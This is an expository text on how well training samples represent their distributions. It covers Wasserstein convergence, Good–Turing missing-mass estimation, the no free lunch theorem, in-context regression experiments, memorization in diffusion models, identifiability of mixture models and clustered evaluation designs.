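Total variation distance ignores how similar two outcomes are. A distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 0.001 are at a distance of 1, as they would be if the second always gave 1,000. A measure that respects similarity is the Wasserstein distance. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, trace it to a problem that the French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed in 1781: how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. Treat one distribution as the pile and the other as the ditch.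 The distance is the average distance that a grain travels under the best plan:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\gamma}\,\|X-Y\|$$

Each plan $\gamma$ is a joint distribution of starting points $X$ with distribution $P$ and end points $Y$ with distribution $Q$. In the example with 0 and 0.001, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001.

By this measure, the empirical distribution does approach a continuous one, but slowly. Chewi and colleagues show that for data in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the expected distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ if $d$ is 1 and like $n^{-1/d}$ if $d$ is 3 or more, with two dimensions as a borderline case. No better rate holds for all distributions on the cube. At the $n^{-1/d}$ rate, halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. For grayscale photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, which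 are points in 10,000 dimensions, the factor is $2^{10{,}000}$, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

The reason is that a high-dimensional space has too much room. If we spread a million points evenly over a unit square, each one has a cell with sides of 0.001. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, the cells have sides of 0.25, so most places in the cube are far from any point. Halving the sides takes 1,024 times as many points, because every cell has to be split in two along each of the ten dimensions. Choosing the points cleverly instead of sampling them doesn't change the rate. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the lower limit applies to every distribution supported on at most $n$ points.

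Real data may vary in far fewer ways than the number of dimensions suggests. Photographs of one mole taken with one camera have thousands of pixels, but they differ mainly in angle, distance and lighting. If the data lie on a five-dimensional surface inside a much larger space, Weed and Bach's results imply that the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times the data. The data don't have to lie exactly on the surface. If distances are scaled so that the whole space has a diameter of at most 1, and the data lie within 0.01 of a suitable five-dimensional set, the error would still shrink at the faster rate up to about 41 million examples. After that, the small deviations from the surface could slow the rate to that of the larger space.

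We can't confirm such a structure from the sample alone, because the sample doesn't show detail finer than the gaps between examples. Weed and Bach also show that the error can follow almost any pattern of gradually slowing convergence, so it may fall slowly later even if it has fallen quickly so far.

Wasserman (2015), in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, criticizes untestable assumptions more broadly. Wasserman calls an assumption fragile if it holds for one distribution but fails for another that no reliable test could tell apart from it at the given sample size $n$. Two distributions are indistinguishable if their total variation distance is much smaller than $1/n$. For example, take a distribution on a five-dimensional surface, and replace one draw in a million with a random point from the entire space. The new distribution is no longer five-dimensional, but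 a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of the stray points.

One stray point in a million hardly changes an average, so for many purposes it wouldn't matter, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a strange new photograph could have come from the same distribution.

### Outcomes that have not appeared yet

Surprisingly, the sample does contain good evidence about how much of the distribution it has missed. Suppose a biologist catches 10,000 insects, and 1,200 of the species turn up exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the species that have not turned up at all. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, in the 1940s. Their estimate is the number of outcomes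 seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws:

$$\hat{M}_0=\frac{1{,}200}{10{,}000}=0.12$$

So there is about a 12% chance that the next insect will belong to a new species.

This works because the order of an exchangeable sample carries no information, so any of the 10,000 insects could equally well have been the last one caught. The last insect was new when it was caught if and only if no other insect in the collection belongs to its species, which is true of 12% of the insects. The 10,000th insect therefore had a 12% chance of being new, and the 10,001st has nearly the same chance.

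The estimate is accurate even if there are infinitely many species. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case expected squared error after $n$ draws is between $0.608/n$ and $0.618/n$. With 10,000 draws, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. Geneticists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the Good–Turing estimate to analyze false statements by language models.

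The biologist still doesn't know what the missing species are, and may not know how many there are. If hardly any of the rare species has turned up twice, the sample would look much the same whether there were ten million of them or ten billion. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, for the number of new species that a larger sample would add. The estimate works well for samples up to twice the original size but can become unstable beyond that.

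If no two photographs in a training set are alike, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 100%. This means the next photograph will almost certainly be new too, but the estimate doesn't indicate what it will show.

### A billion points or a continuum?

A sample without repeats can hide an even more basic fact, whether the distribution is continuous. Suppose a computer generates a billion points at random in a cube and stores them. Each draw is then one of the stored points, chosen with equal probability. A researcher who doesn't know this receives 1,000 draws.

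The 1,000 draws form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of being the same point, so the chance of any repeat is about 0.05%. Without a repeat, the draws are 1,000 different points that the computer generated at random, exactly as if they had come from the continuous uniform distribution on the cube. So no statistical test can identify which of the two distributions produced the draws appreciably better than guessing would.

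Yet the total variation distance between these distributions is 1, because only a billion points can occur under the first, and those points have a total probability of zero under the second. It would take about 37,000 draws from the first distribution to have an even chance of seeing a repeat. The number of draws needed grows with the square root of the number of stored points, so a billion billion points would require more than a billion draws.

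This supports one researcher's claim, in the online debate in the previous section, that many distributions could have produced any given dataset. But the researcher went too far in saying that the new example could have any probability. If a particular input had a probability above 0.3%, it would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws. Its absence is therefore good evidence that its probability is lower, at least if someone specified the input in advance, but the probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.3%.

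### Estimating a loss instead

The two distributions in the computer example differ completely in which inputs are possible. But if a classifier was trained before the computer generated its billion points, its error rate on the stored points will typically differ from its error rate on the whole cube by less than 0.00002. So it hardly matters which distribution is the true one if you only want to know how often the classifier is wrong.

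This is why a held-out set is so useful: a fixed model's loss turns each example, however complicated, into a single number. Wasserman recommends holding out a random half of the data. With $m$ held-out examples, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the population loss is

$$\hat{R}\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the held-out half and $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual losses. If a skin cancer classifier is wrong on 8% of 10,000 held-out photographs, the interval runs from about 7.5% to 8.5%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula.

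Wasserman applied this to a wine dataset, using half of the data to select five variables, including alcohol content and pH. The 95% interval for the selected model's loss was 0.46 to 0.53, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for a model with no variables. Neither interval required an assumption about the form of the true relationship, such as linearity.

Chewi and colleagues explain that the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution is the largest error we could make by using the sample to estimate the average of any function that changes no faster than its input. For each such function chosen in advance, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. But knowing the distribution means getting all these averages right together, including those of functions that depend on the sample itself. One such function is an input's distance to the nearest training example. Its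 average over the training set is zero, but with a million training points drawn uniformly from the ten-dimensional unit cube, its average over the cube is more than 0.2.

The margin also depends on how many models the developers try on the held-out set. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a margin of 1.36 percentage points for one model and 10,000 held-out examples, the same as for the household incomes. If the developers try a thousand models that they fixed beforehand, a margin that covers all of them is only 2.3 points.

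The classifier's 8% error rate is an average, so the mistakes could be scattered, or they could include every photograph of one uncommon type of mole. If that type makes up one photograph in 10,000, the held-out set probably contains at most two examples of it. We would need many more to measure the loss on that type separately, so we face the same difficulty with rare outcomes once we want to estimate more than a few averages.

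### No free lunch

A held-out set can show that a model works on new examples, but not why. In 1996, the mathematician David Wolpert published a theorem showing that no learning method works on new inputs in every possible world. In a simple version, each input in a finite set has a correct label of yes or no. A learner sees some of the labels and predicts the rest. Averaged over every possible labeling, the error rate of those predictions is exactly 1/2, whatever method the learner uses.

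To prove this, suppose there are ten inputs, each with two possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of seven. The other three can have eight combinations of labels, all of which fit what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts for those three, one combination makes all its predictions right, three make two right, three make one right and one makes none right. Across the eight combinations, it averages 1.5 right out of 3, the same as guessing. A method that chose the rule with the worst record on the seven known inputs would do equally well on the other three.

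A complete description of $P(X)$ would show which inputs are common, but the labels of the remaining inputs could still be anything. The result also doesn't depend on a changing world, since the correct labels stay fixed throughout.

We don't expect all labelings to be equally likely. Almost all of them have no pattern, whereas similar photographs of moles tend to have the same diagnosis. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect learning to fail in practice, but it does imply that any explanation of why a method succeeds has to mention some regularity in the world that the method exploits. For example, it isn't enough to point out that a large neural network can represent almost any function, because that includes the functions that fit the training set and are wrong everywhere else.

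We can benefit from the regularity without identifying it. As one side of the online debate pointed out, a learner with the wrong assumptions would do badly on held-out examples. A low held-out loss is therefore evidence that the learner's assumptions suit the distribution, at least for common inputs. But we can't tell from the loss what those assumptions are, or what they imply about inputs too rare to appear in the held-out set. A generative model also needs assumptions to go beyond its training images, and researchers can most easily judge how good those assumptions are when they have created the distribution themselves.

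## What do experiments show when the distribution is known?

Nobody can recover the true distribution of real photographs from a sample, so nobody can check a trained model against it. Researchers therefore often define the distribution themselves by writing a program that generates examples. They can then draw as many new examples as they need to measure the population loss as precisely as they like. If the program is simple enough, they can also calculate the best possible predictions and compare the model's predictions with them.

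A model that minimized its training loss perfectly would be the ideal model for the training examples rather than for the process that generated them. When researchers know that process, they can work out both ideal models and see which one a trained model ends up closer to.

### Regression tasks from a finite list

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using tasks simple enough to solve exactly. Each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. Each input $x$ is a list of eight random numbers, and its target $y$ is $w\cdot x$ plus noise. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads up to sixteen input-target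 pairs from one task and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. To do this well, it has to work out $w$ from the prompt.

In the underlying task distribution, the hidden numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. But the transformer trained on only $M$ tasks from that task distribution. For each training sequence, the program picked one of these $M$ tasks at random and generated new inputs and noise. Tasks therefore repeated during training, and the training tasks form an empirical distribution with weight $1/M$ on each.

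The ideal predictor for the training tasks uses the list of $M$ tasks. It weights each task by how well that task explains the pairs seen so far:

$$\hat{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, usually 0.25. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. The ideal predictor for the underlying distribution is ridge regression, which fits a line to the pairs and pulls the estimate slightly toward zero:

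$$\hat{w}=\left(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far.

For example, suppose that each task has only one hidden number, $w$, which is −1, 0.5 or 2 in the training tasks and 1 in a new task. After one pair with $x=1$ and $y=1$, dMMSE estimates 0.77 and ridge regression 0.80. After ten such pairs, ridge regression estimates 0.98, but dMMSE estimates 0.50, the nearest training value, and more pairs like these would only increase the weight it gives to that wrong value.

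With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. dMMSE did too, because more training tasks leave smaller gaps between them, but the transformer approached ridge regression with far fewer tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on two and four times as many sequences without adding any tasks. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra training brought the transformer closer to dMMSE, as one would expect. But with $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. At $2^{15}$ tasks, even the shortest of these runs contained about 3,900 sequences per task, so the transformer had plenty of opportunity to learn the list. It solved new tasks nearly as well as possible, even though dMMSE would have achieved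 a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, which switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, and the switch stayed where it was. This is fairly good evidence that longer training would not have brought the transformer to dMMSE, although no finite run can rule out a later change. Rough storage of the list does not seem to explain the result either, because the transformer also beat a blurred version of dMMSE that Raventós and colleagues built with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. Capacity did matter, though, because adding layers to the small transformer raised the number of tasks at which it switched.

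When the hidden numbers came from a Laplace distribution, for which a different predictor is optimal, transformers with enough training tasks approached that predictor instead of ridge regression. They must therefore have learned the shape of the task distribution from the sample of tasks, rather than having a built-in bias toward ridge regression that happened to suit the earlier tasks.

They also needed surprisingly few tasks. With 8, 16 and 32 hidden numbers, the switch came at roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks. The number of tasks needed to fill the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of hidden numbers, so the transformers can't have relied on having seen a similar task before.

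The "new" tasks in these experiments were not on the list, but they came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, also consider test tasks from a different distribution. They find a trade-off in how often extreme tasks should occur in training. If the task distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme tasks are not very rare, a model is better at recognizing an unusual task from its prompt. However, a few extreme tasks can dominate a small training set, so the model needs more training tasks before its training loss is a good guide to its population loss. Experiments on several kinds of random process supported this. They also cite three other studies from 2025 in which in-context learning extended only a limited way beyond the training distribution.

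### Repeated images and fresh images

Raventós and colleagues gave their transformer fresh inputs in every sequence, but developers usually train image classifiers on the same images many times. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured how much this repetition costs. They compared two copies of a network with the same design and training procedure. The copy in what they call the Real World goes through a fixed training set again and again, while the copy in the Ideal World gets new examples at every step. After $t$ steps,

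$$\text{test error}_{\text{Real}}(t)=\text{test error}_{\text{Ideal}}(t)+\text{gap}(t)$$

These experiments compare two test errors, and the difference between them is the error due to having a finite sample. Studies of generalization usually compare a network's test error with its training error. That isn't very informative for a modern network that fits its training set perfectly, because its training error is zero and the difference is just the test error.

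The Ideal World needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so a hundred passes through it correspond to 5 million fresh images. Nakkiran and colleagues did not have that many real photographs, so they made a substitute called CIFAR-5m. They generated 6 million images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and labeled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. The images are fairly realistic, since a network trained on 50,000 of them correctly classified 91.2% of CIFAR-10's real test images.

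Nakkiran and colleagues then trained 500 randomly chosen network designs in both worlds. They measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A design's test errors in the two worlds were often within 3 percentage points of each other, although the Ideal World networks were trained on a hundred times as many different images. Designs that learned quickly from fresh images also did well with repeated ones. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, did much better on test images than a fully connected network that could represent all the same functions. Both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly, so their training errors did not explain the difference, but the convolutional network also learned faster in the Ideal World.

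Fresh data can still help. Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each comparison when the Real World network's training error fell below 1%. After that point, the Real World network can learn little more from its training set, while the Ideal World network keeps improving. The gap was also larger for small training sets and for training without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images). The result also depends on the measure of performance. In one comparison, the two networks had similar test errors but very different test losses, because repeated training had made the Real World network overconfident.

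If the diffusion model that generated CIFAR-5m had memorized CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, CIFAR-5m would contain about 120 copies of each. The "fresh" images would then mostly be repeats, and the gap would be small for that reason alone. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with 155,000 real photographs of birds and hunting dogs. They trained the Real World networks on 10,000 photographs for 120 passes, and approximated the Ideal World with fewer than eight passes through the whole collection. The test errors were again close, so the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the generated images, although this Ideal World had some repetition too.

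In the regression experiments, when the number of training tasks was above the switching point, the small transformer's learning curve closely followed that of a transformer with an unlimited supply of tasks. Below that point, the curves separated, and more training on the same tasks made the transformer worse at new ones. Repetition seems to do little harm only if the sample is varied enough or training stops early enough. Diffusion models clearly show the effects of both variety and early stopping, and their ideal solution for the training set is especially easy to recognize.

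### Why a perfect diffusion model would copy

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a training image and have a network estimate the original. They do this at many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and remove it a little at a time, using the network's estimates.

The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original. The best estimate for a given noisy image is therefore the average of all the originals it could have come from, weighted by how probable each one is. Under the underlying distribution, the average would cover every possible image. But the training loss involves only the $n$ training images, $x^1,\ldots,x^n$, so the best estimate is a weighted average of these. If the noisy image is $z=\alpha x+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\alpha$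 and $\sigma$ set the noise level, the estimate that minimizes the training loss is

$$\hat{x}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,x^i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-\alpha x^i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is dMMSE again, with images in place of tasks. Researchers usually describe it in terms of the score, the direction in which the log probability density of noisy images rises fastest. The estimate above corresponds to the empirical score function, $(\alpha\hat{x}(z)-z)/\sigma^2$.

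As the noise decreases, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to $z/\alpha$, so the estimate becomes that image and the generating process ends there. The weights become lopsided well before the noise is low. For example, two training images of 1,024 pixels might differ by 0.2 in every pixel. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one of them (with $\alpha=1$) would make it look like static to a person, but the formula would typically give the correct original several hundred million times as much weight as the other image, because each pixel contributes a little evidence. With so many pixels, many originals can remain plausible at low noise only if the number of training images is exponential in the number of pixels.

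Captions make the problem worse. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, a 2026 paper, considers training images that each have a unique condition, such as a caption. The empirical distribution for each condition then contains only one image, so a model that exactly minimizes the training loss generates that image from any starting noise.

An image generator that produces new images must therefore have failed to minimize its training loss. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, also from 2026, cites a study that attributes generalization to this failure.

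### When copying begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long the failure lasts. They trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 by 32 grayscale pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted as copies those whose nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

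The generated images reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The model began to copy training photographs after about $300n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of photographs in the training set. With 1,024 photographs, that is about 300,000 steps, which leaves a long period in which the model produces good new images. With 32,768, it would be nearly 10 million. With fewer than about 330, by the same rule, copies would appear before the images reached their best quality.

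The delay was still proportional to $n$ when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set in every step, so that all the models had seen each of their photographs equally often. The delay therefore doesn't arise just because a model with a larger training set sees each photograph less often in a given number of steps. Their explanation is that the empirical score function has a smooth part, which is close to the true score, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training images, and that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. They confirmed the two time scales mathematically for a simplified network and data from a normal distribution, for which the true score is known.

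Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality with a much larger network. It had about 500 million parameters and trained on at most 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, so it had ample capacity to memorize them, yet it generated new images first and copies of training images later. Text from Wikipedia gave the same result. In their analysis, memorizing requires a separate local feature around each training example. Each feature affects only about $1/n$ of the training loss, which is roughly why it takes a time proportional to $n$ to learn.

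Favero and colleagues also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Starting from the same noise, the models generated nearly identical faces until copying began, and then each drifted toward its own training set. Before that point, the generated faces evidently depended very little on which sample the model had seen. Because the models had the same architecture, they could also have shared the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that they had found the underlying distribution.

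### A mixture with a known answer

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* by choosing a source for which they could write down the correct answer. Their data come from a mixture of $K$ normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, each with variance $\sigma_\star^2$ in every direction. The model is also a mixture, with $M$ adjustable components, so it can match the source exactly if $M=K$. If $M$ instead equals the number of training points $N$, the model can put one infinitely narrow component on each point, which gives the copying solution from the formula above.

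For sizes in between, Buchanan and colleagues compared two imaginary models. One knows the true mixture. The other has stored $M$ of the training points and ignores the rest. They then calculated how far each model's training loss is above the minimum, which is the loss of a model that has stored all $N$ points. In high dimensions, the excess losses are approximately

$$\text{true mixture: }\ \frac{d\sigma_\star^2}{\psi\sigma_\star^2+1},\qquad\qquad M\text{ stored points: }\ C\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)d\sigma_\star^2$$

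where $\psi$ is the ratio of signal to noise and $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2. Even the true mixture has an excess loss, because it doesn't include the accidents of the sample. Storing points is worse at first, but its excess loss falls steadily to zero as $M$ approaches $N$, so at some fraction of $N$ it becomes the better way to reduce the training loss.

Buchanan and colleagues guessed that a trained model would switch from generalizing to copying at this crossing point. In their experiments, the model started producing mostly copies when $M$ reached about four-fifths of $N$, or 160 components for 200 training points. They had to choose how much each noise level counts and fitted those weights to the observed switches, so the four-fifths didn't come from the theory alone. The theory did predict that $M$ at the switch would be proportional to $N$, and the fitted version was accurate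 to within one or two components on average, including in settings left out of the fit. A more realistic source, which colored pictures of clothing at random, produced a similar switch.

This is the clearest case in which capacity determines the outcome. The model couldn't store every point, so it stored points only when that reduced the training loss more than learning the mixture did. Limited capacity doesn't explain why the network in Favero and colleagues' experiment generalized first, because that network had room for all its training images.

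### What the models learn before they copy

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, divide explanations for why large diffusion models don't memorize their training images into three families, based on limited capacity, the way training proceeds, and the architecture. They consider the question "largely resolved" because the time needed to memorize grows with the training set, so with enough images no reasonable training run lasts that long. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed that this time grows linearly. Larger networks started copying training images sooner but also produced better images before they did, which is hard to explain by the ratio of capacity to data alone.

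Others are less satisfied. A few months earlier, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* had called it unresolved whether diffusion models "truly generalise at all". Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, still see a fundamental mystery and propose an answer based on limited information, in which each pixel of the estimate is calculated from only a small patch of the noisy image around it. The estimate is still the same weighted average of training images, but each image's weight now depends on how well it fits that patch. Many images fit a small patch, so different parts of the picture can draw on different training images, and the whole can be new.

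Hunt and colleagues show that copying begins when a patch carries more information about the original image than the logarithm of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, that threshold is about 15.6 bits, or roughly sixteen yes-or-no answers. A patch with fewer bits can't identify the original, so the average stays spread over many images.

This calculation involves no neural network, but it predicted the individual images that trained networks generated from given noise. The agreement was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training set, with an $r^2$ of around 0.9 (1 would be perfect), and then slowly declined. Hunt and colleagues' account of what a network computes early in training is compatible with Bonnaire and colleagues' findings about how long it takes to start copying.

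Hunt and colleagues also applied the patch calculation to two separate sets of images. Like the two models that generated the same faces, the calculation produced nearly the same pictures from both sets, and these resembled the trained networks' pictures. So two models can agree because both combine local patches in the same way. Their agreement shows that the output doesn't depend much on the sample, but not that it follows the underlying distribution.

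Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, give a mathematical example of a model that produces new data from the wrong distribution. They study a simplified form of training that approximates very wide networks, with about as many examples as dimensions. At first, the model learns the covariance of the data, meaning how the dimensions vary together. Then its training loss falls almost to zero as it fits narrow bumps around the training points, but away from those points it loses what it learned about the covariance. It starts to copy the training data only after a far longer time. Until then, it generates data from a normal distribution, even if the real distribution has a very different shape. So a model can reach a nearly perfect training loss without copying its training data and still not have learned the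 distribution.

*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, published in July 2026, proves that a diffusion model with a small training loss can't also have a small population loss unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, whatever the network. In ordinary prediction tasks, by contrast, a network can fit its training set perfectly and still predict well. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, from September, finds a gradual transition between the two cases, with overfitting harmless if training uses a single noisy version of each example and increasingly harmful as the number of noisy versions grows.

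Any of this is hard to see in real images with standard quality measures, which compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. Marion and Wu found that the generated images stayed almost equally distant from the training images and the test images throughout training, even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies. The training and test sets are so similar as collections that a model that reproduces one also scores well on the other.

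When the source is known, researchers can check more directly whether a model has learned it. Favero and colleagues generated sequences from a random artificial grammar with several levels of rules, much as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. A diffusion model learned the lowest-level rules first. With a moderate number of training sequences, it began copying them before it had learned the higher levels, so even at its best, its new sequences were only partly grammatical. With more sequences, it learned the entire grammar before any copying began. A model can therefore produce new sequences without having fully learned the source.

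### From synthetic sources to real ones

A synthetic source is a model of the data researchers care about, so they have to argue that its results apply to real data. Some of the numbers clearly don't carry over, such as four-fifths of the training points, which is a count of mixture components that an ordinary image network doesn't have. The figure of 300 steps per photograph came from real faces, but it also depends on the network and the training method. Wider networks started copying sooner, and on synthetic data, a more common optimizer than the one in the main experiments needed far fewer steps.

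There is stronger evidence that copying time is proportional to the size of the training set. Researchers have found this with faces, small photographs and Wikipedia text. They didn't need to know the distribution, because they could detect copies by comparing the output with the training set. It is much harder to show that a model has learned the right distribution before it starts copying. The direct evidence for that comes from regression tasks, mixtures and artificial grammars, whose simple rules may make them unusually easy to learn.

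The switch to the underlying distribution also occurred when Raventós and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and the shape of the task distribution, so it isn't specific to normal distributions in eight dimensions. This is one reason to expect it with other sources. But all their tasks were linear, and the source stayed the same throughout training, so the experiments don't show whether the switch would occur with nonlinear tasks or a changing source.

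They also knew how many tasks there were and which one each sequence came from. They point out that it is less clear how to divide a large text collection into tasks, or how to measure how varied those tasks are. Without such a division, nobody can tell whether a collection of web pages is varied enough for a model to start generalizing.

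## Can a training set be divided into sub-distributions?

Anyone can divide a dataset. The owner of a collection of skin photographs could sort it by clinic, by camera, by year or by the first letter of the file name, and each of these would turn the collection into a mixture. Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018), in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*, write a mixture of $K$ parts as

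$$\Gamma=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\gamma_k,\qquad \lambda_k>0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k=1$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the distribution of part $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. In a dataset, the weight of a part is its share of the examples, and the formula holds whatever the parts are. It is harder to find a division that corresponds to a real difference in where the examples came from, and the examples alone often can't reveal one.

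### One collection, three divisions

Suppose that 30% of the photographs in a collection show a malignant mole. They came from two clinics, but nobody recorded which photograph came from which. Here are three possibilities:

| Division | Weights of the clinics | Malignant at each clinic | Malignant overall | Two photographs from one clinic both malignant | Three photographs from one clinic all malignant |
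|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10% and 50% | 30% | 13% | 6.3% |
| B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 20% and 70% | 30% | 13% | 7.5% |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 30% and 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |

If all we have is a shuffled pile of diagnoses, these three divisions predict exactly the same data, and a larger pile would not help. Nor would richer data be enough on its own. Aragam and colleagues point out that if we cut the set of possible outcomes into any parts $A_1,\ldots,A_K$ of positive probability, then for every event $B$

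$$\Gamma(B)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Gamma(A_k)\cdot\frac{\Gamma(B\cap A_k)}{\Gamma(A_k)}$$

This is a mixture with weights $\Gamma(A_k)$, and we could have cut anywhere. Knowing the number of parts in advance doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Assumptions about the shape of the parts sometimes leave only one way to divide a distribution. For example, a finite mixture of normal distributions splits into normal distributions in only one way. But Aragam and colleagues draw a curve made of three normal distributions and show that it splits into two parts in three equally valid ways if each part may have more than one hump. For a clinic's photographs, it is hard to guess what shape to assume, because the distribution has 10,000 dimensions.

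Knowing which examples belong together is more useful. Suppose the photographs arrive in envelopes, each from a single unidentified clinic. With enough envelopes, we could estimate how often two photographs from the same envelope are both malignant, which would distinguish C from the other divisions. Pairs would not distinguish A from B, so we would need to compare three photographs from the same envelope at a time. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) proves a general version of this. For a mixture of $m$ parts, groups of $2m-1$ examples (three photographs per envelope for two clinics) always contain enough information to rule out every other mixture with at most $m$ parts, and no smaller group size always does.

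### What a wrong division can cost

Developers often want to divide a training set so they can find patterns that hold in every part, which they hope will also hold elsewhere. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can go wrong, using pictures of handwritten digits with two features, shape and color. In the pooled data, the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the color 85% of the time.

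The pooled data could come from two equally large sources in which the shape is equally reliable, but the color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A cautious developer would then rely on the shape. The same pooled data could also come from two sources in which the color agrees with the label 85% of the time in both, but the shape does so 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The developer should then rely on the color, but the pooled data provides no evidence about which pair of sources it came from.

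Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested models on new data in which the unstable feature usually pointed to the wrong label. A method given the true division scored 66.4% when shape was the stable feature and 84.7% when color was. A method that tried to infer the division from the pooled data scored 67.2% in the first case but 17.8% in the second, far below chance. It had a built-in bias toward shape, which was correct only in the first case.

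For graph data, such as molecules, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) found that two methods of inferring the sources did worse than ordinary training, which ignores them. Lin and colleagues recommend using information from outside the examples, such as the time or place of collection. This information is often easy to record, but it is only useful if it is related to the differences that matter.

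### Drawing hospitals first

Knowing the source of each example can also change how much data there seems to be. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100,000 medical images, 1,000 from each of 100 hospitals, and wants to know how well it would work at hospitals in general. The developer can reasonably treat the data as a two-level sample, with 100 hospitals drawn from a large population and 1,000 images drawn from each hospital.

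Images from the same hospital share scanners, staff and a local population, so if the classifier does badly on one of them, it will probably do worse than average on the others. The within-hospital correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is the share of the variance in the loss that comes from differences between hospitals. With $k$ hospitals, $m$ images from each and a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average loss is

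$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{km}=\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\Big[1+(m-1)\rho\Big]$$

The first term on the left comes from the random choice of hospitals, and the second from the random choice of images. For $km$ independent images, the variance would be $\sigma^2/(km)$, so the factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger clustering makes the variance. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is $1+999\times0.1=100.9$, and the 100,000 images give the same variance as about 990 independent ones.

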